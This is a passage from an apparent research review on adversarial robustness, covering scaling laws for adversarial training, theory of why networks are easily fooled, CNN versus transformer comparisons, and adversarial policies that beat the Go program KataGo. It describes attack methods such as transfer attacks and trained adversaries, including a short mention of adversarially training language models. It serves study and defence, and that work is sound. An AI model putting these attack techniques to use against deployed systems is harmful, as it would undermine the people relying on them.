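A generator trained on 50,000 images can add to them because it has its own built-in assumptions about how images vary, which let it produce plausible pictures that lie between the training examples. A steady supply of new pictures also prevents the classifier from memorising a fixed set, as happens in robust overfitting. One of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy, higher than the previous record, which had used real images as well.

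### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

To predict how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images. They fitted the test loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the results. Better images lower both B and E. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

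According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By that standard, the 2023 record of 70.69% came from a network that was too large for its dataset, with 267 million weights. Bartoldson and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it scored 71.59%.

They also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, almost a billion times as many as their own record, which took a little over 10^21 and fell 16 percentage points short. This prediction is a very long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training method. A better method could change the constants, and *MeanSparse* has already added 1.6 percentage points to the same network without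 more training data.

### Some successful attacks also mislead people

The predicted ceiling may partly reflect a flaw in the test. Three members of Bartoldson's team labeled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. On average, they gave the original label to about 64% of these images, compared with about 89% before the attack. If people would label all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

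The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few of the four evaluators (three people and GPT-4) could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Excluding the invalid images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

So a perturbation of up to 8/255 can change what a small photograph shows, at least when the attack targets a robust network. The match with the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence. About three of the ten percentage points that people lost came from images they would have mislabelled without the attack, and three researchers are a small sample. Because the attack targeted the network, 90.46% does not estimate people's accuracy against an attack designed to mislead them.

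### A billion real photographs

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues increased the training data from about 1.3 million labelled photographs to more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce computation, they trained first on small versions of the images with weak attacks, then briefly at full size with stronger ones. Their networks were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

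The table shows robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack. "Large" and "huge" are sizes of transformer.

| Network | Largest dataset | Images processed at reduced size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.3 million images | 256 million | 55.0% |
| Large | 13 million images | 256 million | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million images | 789 million | 58.3% |
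| Large | 400 million images | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 million images | 256 million | 54.8% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion images | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Using ten times as many different images added only 1.1 percentage points when the amount of training stayed the same. Training longer on the larger set added another 2.2 points. The larger network was no better on the small dataset but much better on the largest one. Most of the improvement therefore came from increasing the data, the training time and the network together, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

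Data seems to matter less for networks without adversarial training. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested models against attacks made without access to their gradients, such as random perturbations, masks and style shifts. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of these attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images.

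Larger models still need to be trained against a strong attack. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers adversarially trained language models of different sizes as classifiers. For spam detection, the computation needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% rose about fourfold for each tenfold increase in model size, more slowly than the computation needed for the original training. But when they trained with a weak attack, no model of any size reached the target.

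### What the protection costs

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates that adversarial training takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training when the search for each perturbation takes ten steps. Although their first stage reduced the computation needed, Wang and colleagues still used about 15 times as much as the previous ImageNet record. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation as they used.

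Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust networks with conventional networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. These comparisons are approximate, because about half of the robust networks had no published conventional counterpart of exactly the same design. The gap has narrowed over time, and the leading robust network on CIFAR-10 is 5.9 points less accurate than the best conventional one.

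### Perturbations that were not part of the training

A network trained for one norm is often much less robust in another. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier ImageNet network trained for L-infinity perturbations had a robust accuracy of 57.7% against L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, 47.0% against L2 perturbations of up to 2, and 22.2% against L1 perturbations of up to 75. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A limit of 75 is far below the total of about 2,360 that an L-infinity attack can reach, but it lets an attacker switch 75 values from black to full brightness, whereas no value changed by more than 4 brightness steps during training.

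Larger-scale training reduced this weakness but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues' best network, trained only on L-infinity perturbations, scored 70.4% against L2 perturbations and 46.7% against L1 perturbations.

Other kinds of change are even harder to defend against. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial training of an existing ResNet-50 improved its performance on structural changes to images but not on colour changes. *Auto-ART* summarises work by Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Against the worst of these, accuracy was below random guessing. The strongest settings probably account for much of that result, but it shows that a single leaderboard score is a poor measure of general robustness.

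### Robust networks help attackers fool other networks

An attacker who cannot access a network's weights can build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa tested how adversarial training affects this transfer in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). They trained 36 designs and used four as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in a conventionally trained and an adversarially trained version. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked ImageNet photographs, so lower figures mean better transfer.

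| Substitute network | Conventional target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training protected the targets from attacks built on conventional networks, but made them more vulnerable to attacks built on other robust networks. This is probably because robust networks rely on similar features, which people can also see. An attack has to change those features to fool one robust network, and this misleads other networks that use them. The images that misled Bartoldson's team fit this explanation.

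These tests allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet and large enough to visibly alter a photograph. The results are therefore weaker evidence about how well attacks transfer at 4/255, where a robust target keeps more of its protection.

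## Does the choice of architecture change how easily a network is fooled?

Standard image classifiers of every design lose all their accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets if they are trained in the ordinary way. According to several theorems, this weakness comes from the number of inputs and the random initial weights, which these designs share. Architecture matters more in adversarial training, where changing the activation function alone has added nine percentage points of robust accuracy. Even then, the training recipe and the size of the network often matter more than the type of layer.

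### Vulnerability grows with the square root of the input size

When a perturbation is small enough, a network responds to it almost linearly, so the gradient of the loss determines how much harm an attacker can do. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used this to compare architectures. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can raise the loss by about

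ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with input i, and d is the number of inputs. To keep this sum from growing with d, the average |gᵢ| has to shrink as fast as 1/d.

With standard initial weights, the effect of an adversarial perturbation of fixed size per input on a single linear unit grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of inputs. Designers give each weight a variance inversely proportional to d, which keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about 1/√d in size, and the sizes of d such weights add up to about √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not allow for weights that shrink as inputs are added.

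For example, a random linear unit with 3,072 inputs, each about 1 in size, typically has an output of about 1. An attacker who can change each input by up to 8/255 can change that output by about 1.4. With the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet photograph, the output is still about 1, but the attacker can change it by 9.7.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that deep ReLU networks follow the same rule at initialisation, whether their layers are fully connected or convolutional. A wider network has more paths from each input to the output, but its weights are smaller by exactly enough to cancel this out. The proof assumes that the weights are independent and that each unit is off half the time, regardless of the weights. It does not cover residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, gives smaller gradients than the theorem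 predicts.

Melamed and colleagues made three-layer networks harder to fool by starting with smaller weights. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that in deep networks this would shrink the signal at every layer until training became impossible.

The theorem describes untrained networks, so the paper also tested trained ones. It enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks with equal numbers of weights on each size. Ordinary accuracy did not depend on image size. As the images grew, however, the sum of the gradients grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to fool. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size and, when strong enough, removed it.

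### Untrained networks already have adversarial examples

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that most inputs x to a network with random weights need to move only about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, to reverse its output. Here d is the number of values in the input. An input with 3,072 values of about 1 has a norm of about 55, so the distance is about 1. Following the gradient in small steps finds such a perturbation.

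The reason is again near-linearity. Without bias terms, a ReLU network's output equals the dot product of its gradient and its input, ∇f(x) · x. In high dimensions, a random gradient is almost perpendicular to x, so the output is small compared with the change that a step along the gradient can produce. The proof also has to show that the gradient stays nearly constant during this step, even though units switch on and off.

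Daniely and Schacham needed each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed this restriction for networks of any fixed depth. They credit an earlier paper by Bubeck and colleagues with the two-layer result. Depth is the one design choice that makes a clear difference in this theory. If the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples but also can't tell inputs apart.

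These results concern scaling, and their conditions are far from practical. Bartlett and colleagues' proof requires every layer to have at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer, 3,072 inputs and C = 1, this minimum exceeds 10^200. Experiments are better evidence for networks of normal size. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with each image rescaled to a length of 28. For most images, they found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units.

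### How many weights does a smooth fit need?

Larger networks could in principle be smoother. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a minimum size for networks that fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose a model has p adjustable parameters and fits n training examples with d inputs each, more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Its Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which its output can change, must then be at least of order

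√(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough to fit the data at all, but keeping L constant as the problem grows takes about nd.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of distributions such as points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. On such data, a smooth function is close to its average value almost everywhere, so it matches n random labels of +1 and −1 with a probability of only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

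For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A network with 25 million parameters would need an L of at least about 2.5, on a scale where a typical input has length 1 and the labels are +1 and −1. Real networks are far less smooth than that. CIFAR-10 pixel values vary by about 0.2, so a typical image is at a distance of about 11 from the average image. Attacks on conventional networks succeed at a distance of about 0.3, which is about 1/37 of that. For the output to fall from 1 to 0 over so short a distance, L must be about 37. Ignoring the constants the theorem leaves open, the law requires an L that large only for models with fewer than about 110,000 parameters. Conventional networks have millions, so a shortage of parameters does not explain their fragility.

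Having enough parameters doesn't make a network robust either. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough to fit the training data robustly, using a function that stores every training example and places a smooth bump around each, much like a radial basis function network. Training may never find such a function, and it would be useless on new data. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.4 apart and the bumps have a radius of 1, so the function returns zero for almost every new point. Vardi and colleagues also prove that, in the setting they study, gradient descent produces fragile networks of any width.

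The law may not apply to photographs in this form. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that nd parameters may be unnecessary for data without the isoperimetry property. *Does Order Matter* reports a lower limit on L for general data that grows like n^(1/d). With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for d = 3,072 and 1.7 for d = 20, so the limit hardly restricts L. A network can also avoid the law by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke cite early stopping, which Rice and colleagues found very effective in adversarial training.

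### Small networks fail at adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs far more capacity to classify perturbed images than unperturbed ones. According to Bubeck and Sellke's reading of the group's MNIST experiments, accuracy on perturbed images jumped from about 10%, which is chance, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million.

Bubeck and Sellke compared these figures with their law. The number of pixels is too large to use as d, so they substituted an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives 1 million to 10 million parameters for MNIST. They call the comparison highly speculative because the law concerns fitting the training data, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images.

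For ImageNet, they estimated 10 billion to 100 billion parameters and suggested that robust models might not exist yet because networks were too small. They based that estimate on 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. However, the usual training set has about 1.3 million images, and Pope and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 40. With those figures, the law requires only about 50 million parameters, so it gives little guidance on how large an ImageNet model should be.

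Extra depth doesn't reliably help either. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers and attacked them with AutoAttack. With standard PGD training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5 was 62.4%, 64.2% and 62.5%, respectively. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 28.9% for the shallowest network to 25.6% for the deepest. Changing the training method had a larger effect. Their own method raised the 50-layer network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 72.5%.

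### Shift invariance can bring the boundary closer

Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position in an image, so they can recognise an object wherever it appears. Such built-in invariances are an advantage in Gal and Smith's theorem, but they can also have a drawback.

A linear example shows how architecture can make a classifier easier to fool. Suppose one class of images has a single bright pixel (+1) on a grey background (0), and the other has a dark pixel (−1) in the same place. To fool a linear classifier that looks only at this pixel, an attacker must change the pixel by 1. A linear classifier whose answer never depends on position must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only their sum. If the image has 3,072 pixels, an attacker can cancel that sum by changing each pixel by 1/3,072, an L2 distance of only 0.018.

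Networks with ReLU units can detect patterns before they combine information from different positions, so the effect should be smaller in practice. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared fully connected networks with fully shift-invariant convolutional ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary accuracy was similar, but the fully connected networks were more robust to L2 and L-infinity attacks, especially when large perturbations were allowed. These datasets suit fully connected networks because the digits and clothes are always centred. On photographs, where objects appear in different positions, giving up shift invariance would probably reduce ordinary accuracy a lot.

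### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer's attention layers let each patch of an image take in a weighted average of information from all the others. Early studies reported that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these studies compared networks that differed in size and training. A typical study compared a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with a transformer that has about 86 million.

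"Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?" compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights, after training both for 100 passes through ImageNet. Their ordinary accuracy was 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 0.001, the transformer had 22.1% robust accuracy and the ResNet had 17.8%. But that budget is only about a quarter of one brightness step, too small a change to store in an ordinary image file. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, both networks scored 0%.

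Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, also found that PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of four convolutional designs and three transformers to 0% on CIFAR-10.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255. The table gives their results.

| Network | Activation function | Ordinary accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
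|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The transformer's apparent advantage of nine points disappeared when the ResNet used the transformer's activation function, GELU. According to earlier work cited by Bai and colleagues, a ReLU's slope changes abruptly at zero, which makes its gradients less useful in adversarial training than those of a smooth function like GELU. Bai and colleagues used only one gradient step to find each training perturbation, so the gain from GELU might be smaller with a more thorough search.

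The two networks also needed different training recipes, so the comparison is between two designs that were each trained with a suitable one. The transformer's standard recipe includes strong data augmentation, which alters and mixes the training images. When Bai and colleagues combined this with adversarial training from the start, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy against a five-step PGD attack. Phasing the augmentation in over the first 10 passes through the training data raised this to about 44%. With the ResNet's optimiser and no strong augmentation, the transformer trained steadily, but its accuracy under the 100-step attack was 8.4 points lower. The ResNet's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser.

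Data augmentation also explained a difference that had seemed to come from architecture. One attack pastes up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy under this attack, and ResNet-50 had 19.7%. Training the ResNet with CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another, raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

Transformers were still more accurate on unusual images that no attacker had chosen. DeiT-S was about nine points more accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and further experiments indicated that most of its advantage on unusual images came from the attention layers. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also ranks transformers above most convolutional networks, and finds no relationship between robustness and the number of parameters. Its ranking is based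 on which image frequencies a network relies on and involves no attacks, so it doesn't conflict with Bai and colleagues' results.

### Why transformers can be harder to train adversarially

Transformers can do much worse than convolutional networks when the dataset is small. Wei and colleagues adversarially trained ViT-B/16, a large vision transformer, and DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Every training method they tried gave lower ordinary and robust accuracy on the transformer. With one established method, robust accuracy was 61.0% for the DenseNet and 52.4% for the transformer. With another, it was 62.7% and 48.5%.

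They suggest two reasons. Transformers have no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, so they need more data to learn this. Attention also connects every patch to every other, which may make the gradients used in adversarial training noisier. To test the second idea, they measured how much the average length of the gradient varied between batches of images. The relative variation was 0.345 for the transformer, 0.268 for the DenseNet and 0.247 for a ResNet-18. This fits their explanation, but a poorly trained network might have noisy gradients for other reasons.

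The data seems to matter more than attention. Wang and colleagues' highly robust ImageNet networks were also vision transformers, but they were trained on more than a billion images.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why the perturbation budget matters. In its model, each image has M patches. One patch contains a signal of length ‖μ‖ that identifies the class, and the rest contain random noise. The network has a single attention layer, and the attacker can move every patch by up to τ.

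- If τ is below about ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the layer's internal width, attention learns to pick out the patch with the signal, much as in ordinary training.
- If τ is larger but still below ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel the updates to the attention weights. Every patch keeps a weight of about 1/M, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal and about M times as many training steps.
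- If τ is at least ‖μ‖, every possible classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the middle range, adversarial training removes the benefit of attention. This could contribute to poor results like those of Wei and colleagues, though nobody has shown that attention stays uniform in those networks. It doesn't explain the collapse that Bai and colleagues saw, because they fixed it by changing the augmentation without changing the budget.

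### How much do layer type, size and recipe each matter?

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the broadest comparison so far, covering 40 networks, two adversarial training losses and six small image datasets. The networks had between 5 million and 90 million weights, and each was pretrained on a large collection of images. The researchers used adversarial training at 4/255 to adapt each network to the new dataset, then tested it on unaltered images, three kinds of attack (L-infinity, L2 and L1) and common corruptions such as blur.

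The table compares the effects of different choices using each network's average accuracy, which is its total score divided by 30, the number of combinations of dataset and test. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional design, CoAtNet combines convolution with attention, and TRADES is a loss that penalises differences between a network's predictions for an image and for a perturbed copy of it.

| Choice | Comparison | Average accuracy |
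|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | Best network after 50 passes or 5 passes | 66% or 41% |
| Weights trained | Best network with all weights or only the last layer | 66% or 43% |
| Size | ConvNeXt with 80–90 million or 25–30 million weights | 66% or 50% |
| Loss | Small EdgeNeXt with TRADES or standard adversarial training | 49% or 43% |
| Pre-training data | Medium ConvNeXt, best or worst of three choices | 55% or 50% |
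| Layer type | Best large ConvNeXt or best-ranked CoAtNet | 66% or 62% |

The rows for size, loss and pre-training compare otherwise similar networks. The last row, for layer type, is a less controlled comparison because the two networks also had different pre-training. Even so, changing the layer type made a smaller difference than tripling the size or training for longer.

A convolutional network came first on all six datasets, and no pure transformer was among the top three in any size class. This doesn't prove convolution is better in general. The datasets had only about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each, which probably favours convolutional networks. The researchers also gave every network the same computing time to search for training settings, so they tested fewer settings for slower networks.

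Adversarial pretraining worked best when fine-tuning was limited to the last layer or to five passes. When all the weights were fine-tuned for 50 passes, the best adversarially pretrained network ranked ninth. A network's robustness before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of how robust it can become.

### The first layer and pooling

Some smaller design choices affect how much noise gets through a network. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained image models on ImageNet photographs with added random noise. They recommend larger filters or patches in the first layer, lower image resolution and average pooling. They also proved that doubling the width of a smoothing filter in the first layer can cut the noise energy passing through it to a quarter.

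Kim and colleagues' results are weak evidence that larger patches help a transformer withstand noise. Noise reduced accuracy by almost the same amount in two versions of one transformer, from 79.2% to 62.2% with 16-pixel patches and from 74.9% to 58.4% with 32-pixel patches. The 32-pixel version rose further in the model rankings when noise was added (506 places, compared with 375), but mainly because it started lower. Resolution made a clearer difference. The 16-pixel version lost 17 percentage points with images 224 pixels per side, and its counterpart at 384 pixels lost 21.

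The results for average pooling are more convincing because they come from training otherwise identical ResNets. Replacing max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, with average pooling raised accuracy on noisy aircraft photographs from 27.3% to 43.1%, but the gain on birds was less than one point. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theory also predicts smaller gradients with average pooling, which is a reason to expect some benefit against attackers. Tolerance of random noise is weak evidence of that benefit.

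### Do architectures differ in directions without data?

Few of these studies separate perturbations along the data manifold from perturbations off it, so they give only indirect evidence about regions without training data. Salvatore and colleagues estimated very high dimensions for both ResNet-50 and CLIP, but those models differ in training data as well as design.

The enlarged CIFAR-10 images come closest to a test. Copying pixels adds inputs but no information, so images with 196,608 values still lie in a flat subspace of 3,072 dimensions. The data never varies in the other 193,536 directions. A network could average each block of identical pixels and be exactly as robust to L-infinity attacks as before. Ordinary training did not produce such a network, and the extra sensitivity most likely comes from the new, empty directions. Melamed and colleagues' theorem suggests the same, although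 it covers only two-layer, fully connected networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that adversarial training has much the same effect as shrinking the images back to their original size.

In the same experiments, gradients also differed along the manifold, shrinking on the training images but growing on the test images as training went on. The gap widened in proportion to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training points, networks return to something like their initial, random sensitivity. Training beyond the lowest training loss improved ordinary accuracy but made the networks considerably less robust. Haldar and colleagues, however, reported that very long training improved robustness. Batch normalisation may explain the disagreement, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used it in at least some of their networks, and Haldar and colleagues saw no improvement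 in networks that had it.

Chen and colleagues found a possible difference between convolutional networks and transformers when they blurred adversarial images to remove fine detail (high frequencies). With the right amount of blurring, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose from 0% to around 40%. When only the coarsest structure remained, these networks did about as well on adversarial images as on ordinary ones, while transformers still did 10 to 20 points worse on the adversarial images. Photographs vary least at high frequencies, so attacks on convolutional networks may rely more on directions in which the data hardly varies than attacks on transformers do. Blurring is not a reliable defence, because an attacker who expects it can use the remaining frequencies.

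Shamir and colleagues' method could test whether architecture changes how easily a network is fooled. Researchers could attack a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S of equal accuracy, restrict the attacks to directions on or off the data manifold, and compare the distances needed to fool each network with those needed in random directions. If the transformer needed larger perturbations than the ResNet only off the manifold, its architecture would be reducing the weakness that missing data causes.

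## Does the same pattern appear in game-playing systems and language models?

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays better than the best humans, yet a program that loses to amateurs can beat it in 97% of games. Researchers have tried to fix this weakness with adversarial training and with a change of architecture. These defences worked well against the attack they were built for, but new attacks of the same kind still succeeded. Adversarial training has had similar results in language models, though they are harder to compare with image classifiers.

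### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid of points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

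KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains how the program works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026). A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are most promising and how likely each player is to win. The program then searches by trying the promising moves, having the network evaluate the resulting positions, and repeating this further ahead. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

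Its training data comes from *self-play*, in which the program plays against itself using search. The network learns to predict the moves the search favored and who won. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

KataGo therefore learns mainly about positions that arise when it plays itself. Its training site lists about 95 million games and 4.7 billion rows of training data. Even if each row is a different position, that is less than one part in 10^162 of the 3^361 possible arrangements of empty, black and white points on the board. As with images, this figure alone is not very informative, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that KataGo has never seen, and it usually plays that position superbly.

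### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo's mistakes. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights or gradients.

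According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the adversary first forms a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but rates it as safe with high confidence until it is too late. A human player would escape the trap by capturing the small group inside the ring.

The adversary won all 1,000 test games against KataGo without search, and 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

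The closest counterpart to these positions is a blind spot, a valid input far from the training examples. They are not adversarial examples in the sense used for images, because there is no perturbation budget, the attacker can only make legal moves, and KataGo chooses half the moves. Every position is a valid input with a correct evaluation fixed by the rules, so nothing corresponds to moving off the data manifold.

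### Why rings of stones are difficult

Wu gave Go Magic a plausible explanation for the error. Go players use a rule of thumb to decide whether an eye is real. If the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, the eye is usually false, meaning it won't protect the group. The rule can fail when a group loops back on itself. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, two eyes that look false keep the group alive because the loop connects the stones around them. People find this confusing at first, but usually understand it after a brief explanation.

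Rings are very rare in KataGo's training games, so training did little to teach the network the exceptions. It extrapolates from ordinary groups to rings and gets the answer wrong. This resembles Paknezhad and colleagues' hypothesis for images, in which many rules fit the training data equally well and nothing favours the one that also works outside that data.

KataGo can fail on rare positions even when nobody is attacking it. In a famous problem from an 18th-century Japanese collection, the opponent could capture more than a dozen stones at once, but would lose a larger fight by doing so. Wu says a program trained on normal games is "basically hopeless" at it. He trained a version of KataGo for a week on games that all started from this position, and about halfway through the week, it began finding good moves he had not seen in earlier analyses. Missing data clearly caused much of this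 failure, and more data largely fixed it. But this was a single starting position, whereas rings come in an enormous number of variations.

### Three defences compared

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are far stronger than people, the attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and playing strength doesn't conflict in principle with robustness, since a perfect player would also be perfectly robust.

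The table shows how often each adversary won. The compute column compares the adversary's total training compute with that of the program it attacked. Every adversary used 600 visits per move.

| Defence | Adversary | Adversary's compute | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Original | 10% | 10 million | 72% |
| Seeded positions, to May 2023 | Retrained | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
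| Seeded positions, to December 2023 | Retrained | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, to December 2023 | Retrained | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| Seeded positions, to December 2023 | New, without rings | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, to May 2024 | Retrained | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| Seeded positions, to May 2024 | Retrained | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | From the ninth round | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
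| Nine rounds of attack and defence | From the ninth round | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Original | 393% | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Retrained | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

### Starting games from dangerous positions

KataGo's developers tried the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. They added more positions as Go players found new variations, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

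This worked well against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using search. The December 2023 version, using search, never lost to it.

But retrained adversaries kept finding rings that KataGo misjudged. In Tseng and colleagues' headline result, retraining raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%. They don't say how much search KataGo used in those games, so the figures in the table are more informative. Against the May 2024 network, which had received about 17 months of this training, a retrained adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its ring was larger and more oblong than the original.

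Retraining an earlier adversary to beat the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 chip), less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo's network. The earlier adversary had taken 3,378 GPU-days, which brought the total to 3,671.

The defence helped somewhat. Undefended KataGo lost 72% of games even with ten million visits, while the defended network lost 56% with far less search. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 75% as the defence continued, but the adversaries also changed, so the rise does not show that the extra training was useless.

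### A second weakness, without any rings

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not involve rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

This attack exploits the *superko* rule, which forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. The adversary arranges the board so that the blocked recapture revives one of the adversary's dead groups, which is disastrous for KataGo.

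KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks moves that the rule makes illegal, so the network had the information it needed. I suspect the rule changes the best move so rarely that training did little to teach the network to use this input in such positions.

More search corrects this mistake more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings. Even so, the result suggests that KataGo has other weaknesses that nobody has looked for, and a defence built from known attacks can't cover those.

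### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence was closer to adversarial training for images. Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained the defender until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to maintain its general strength.

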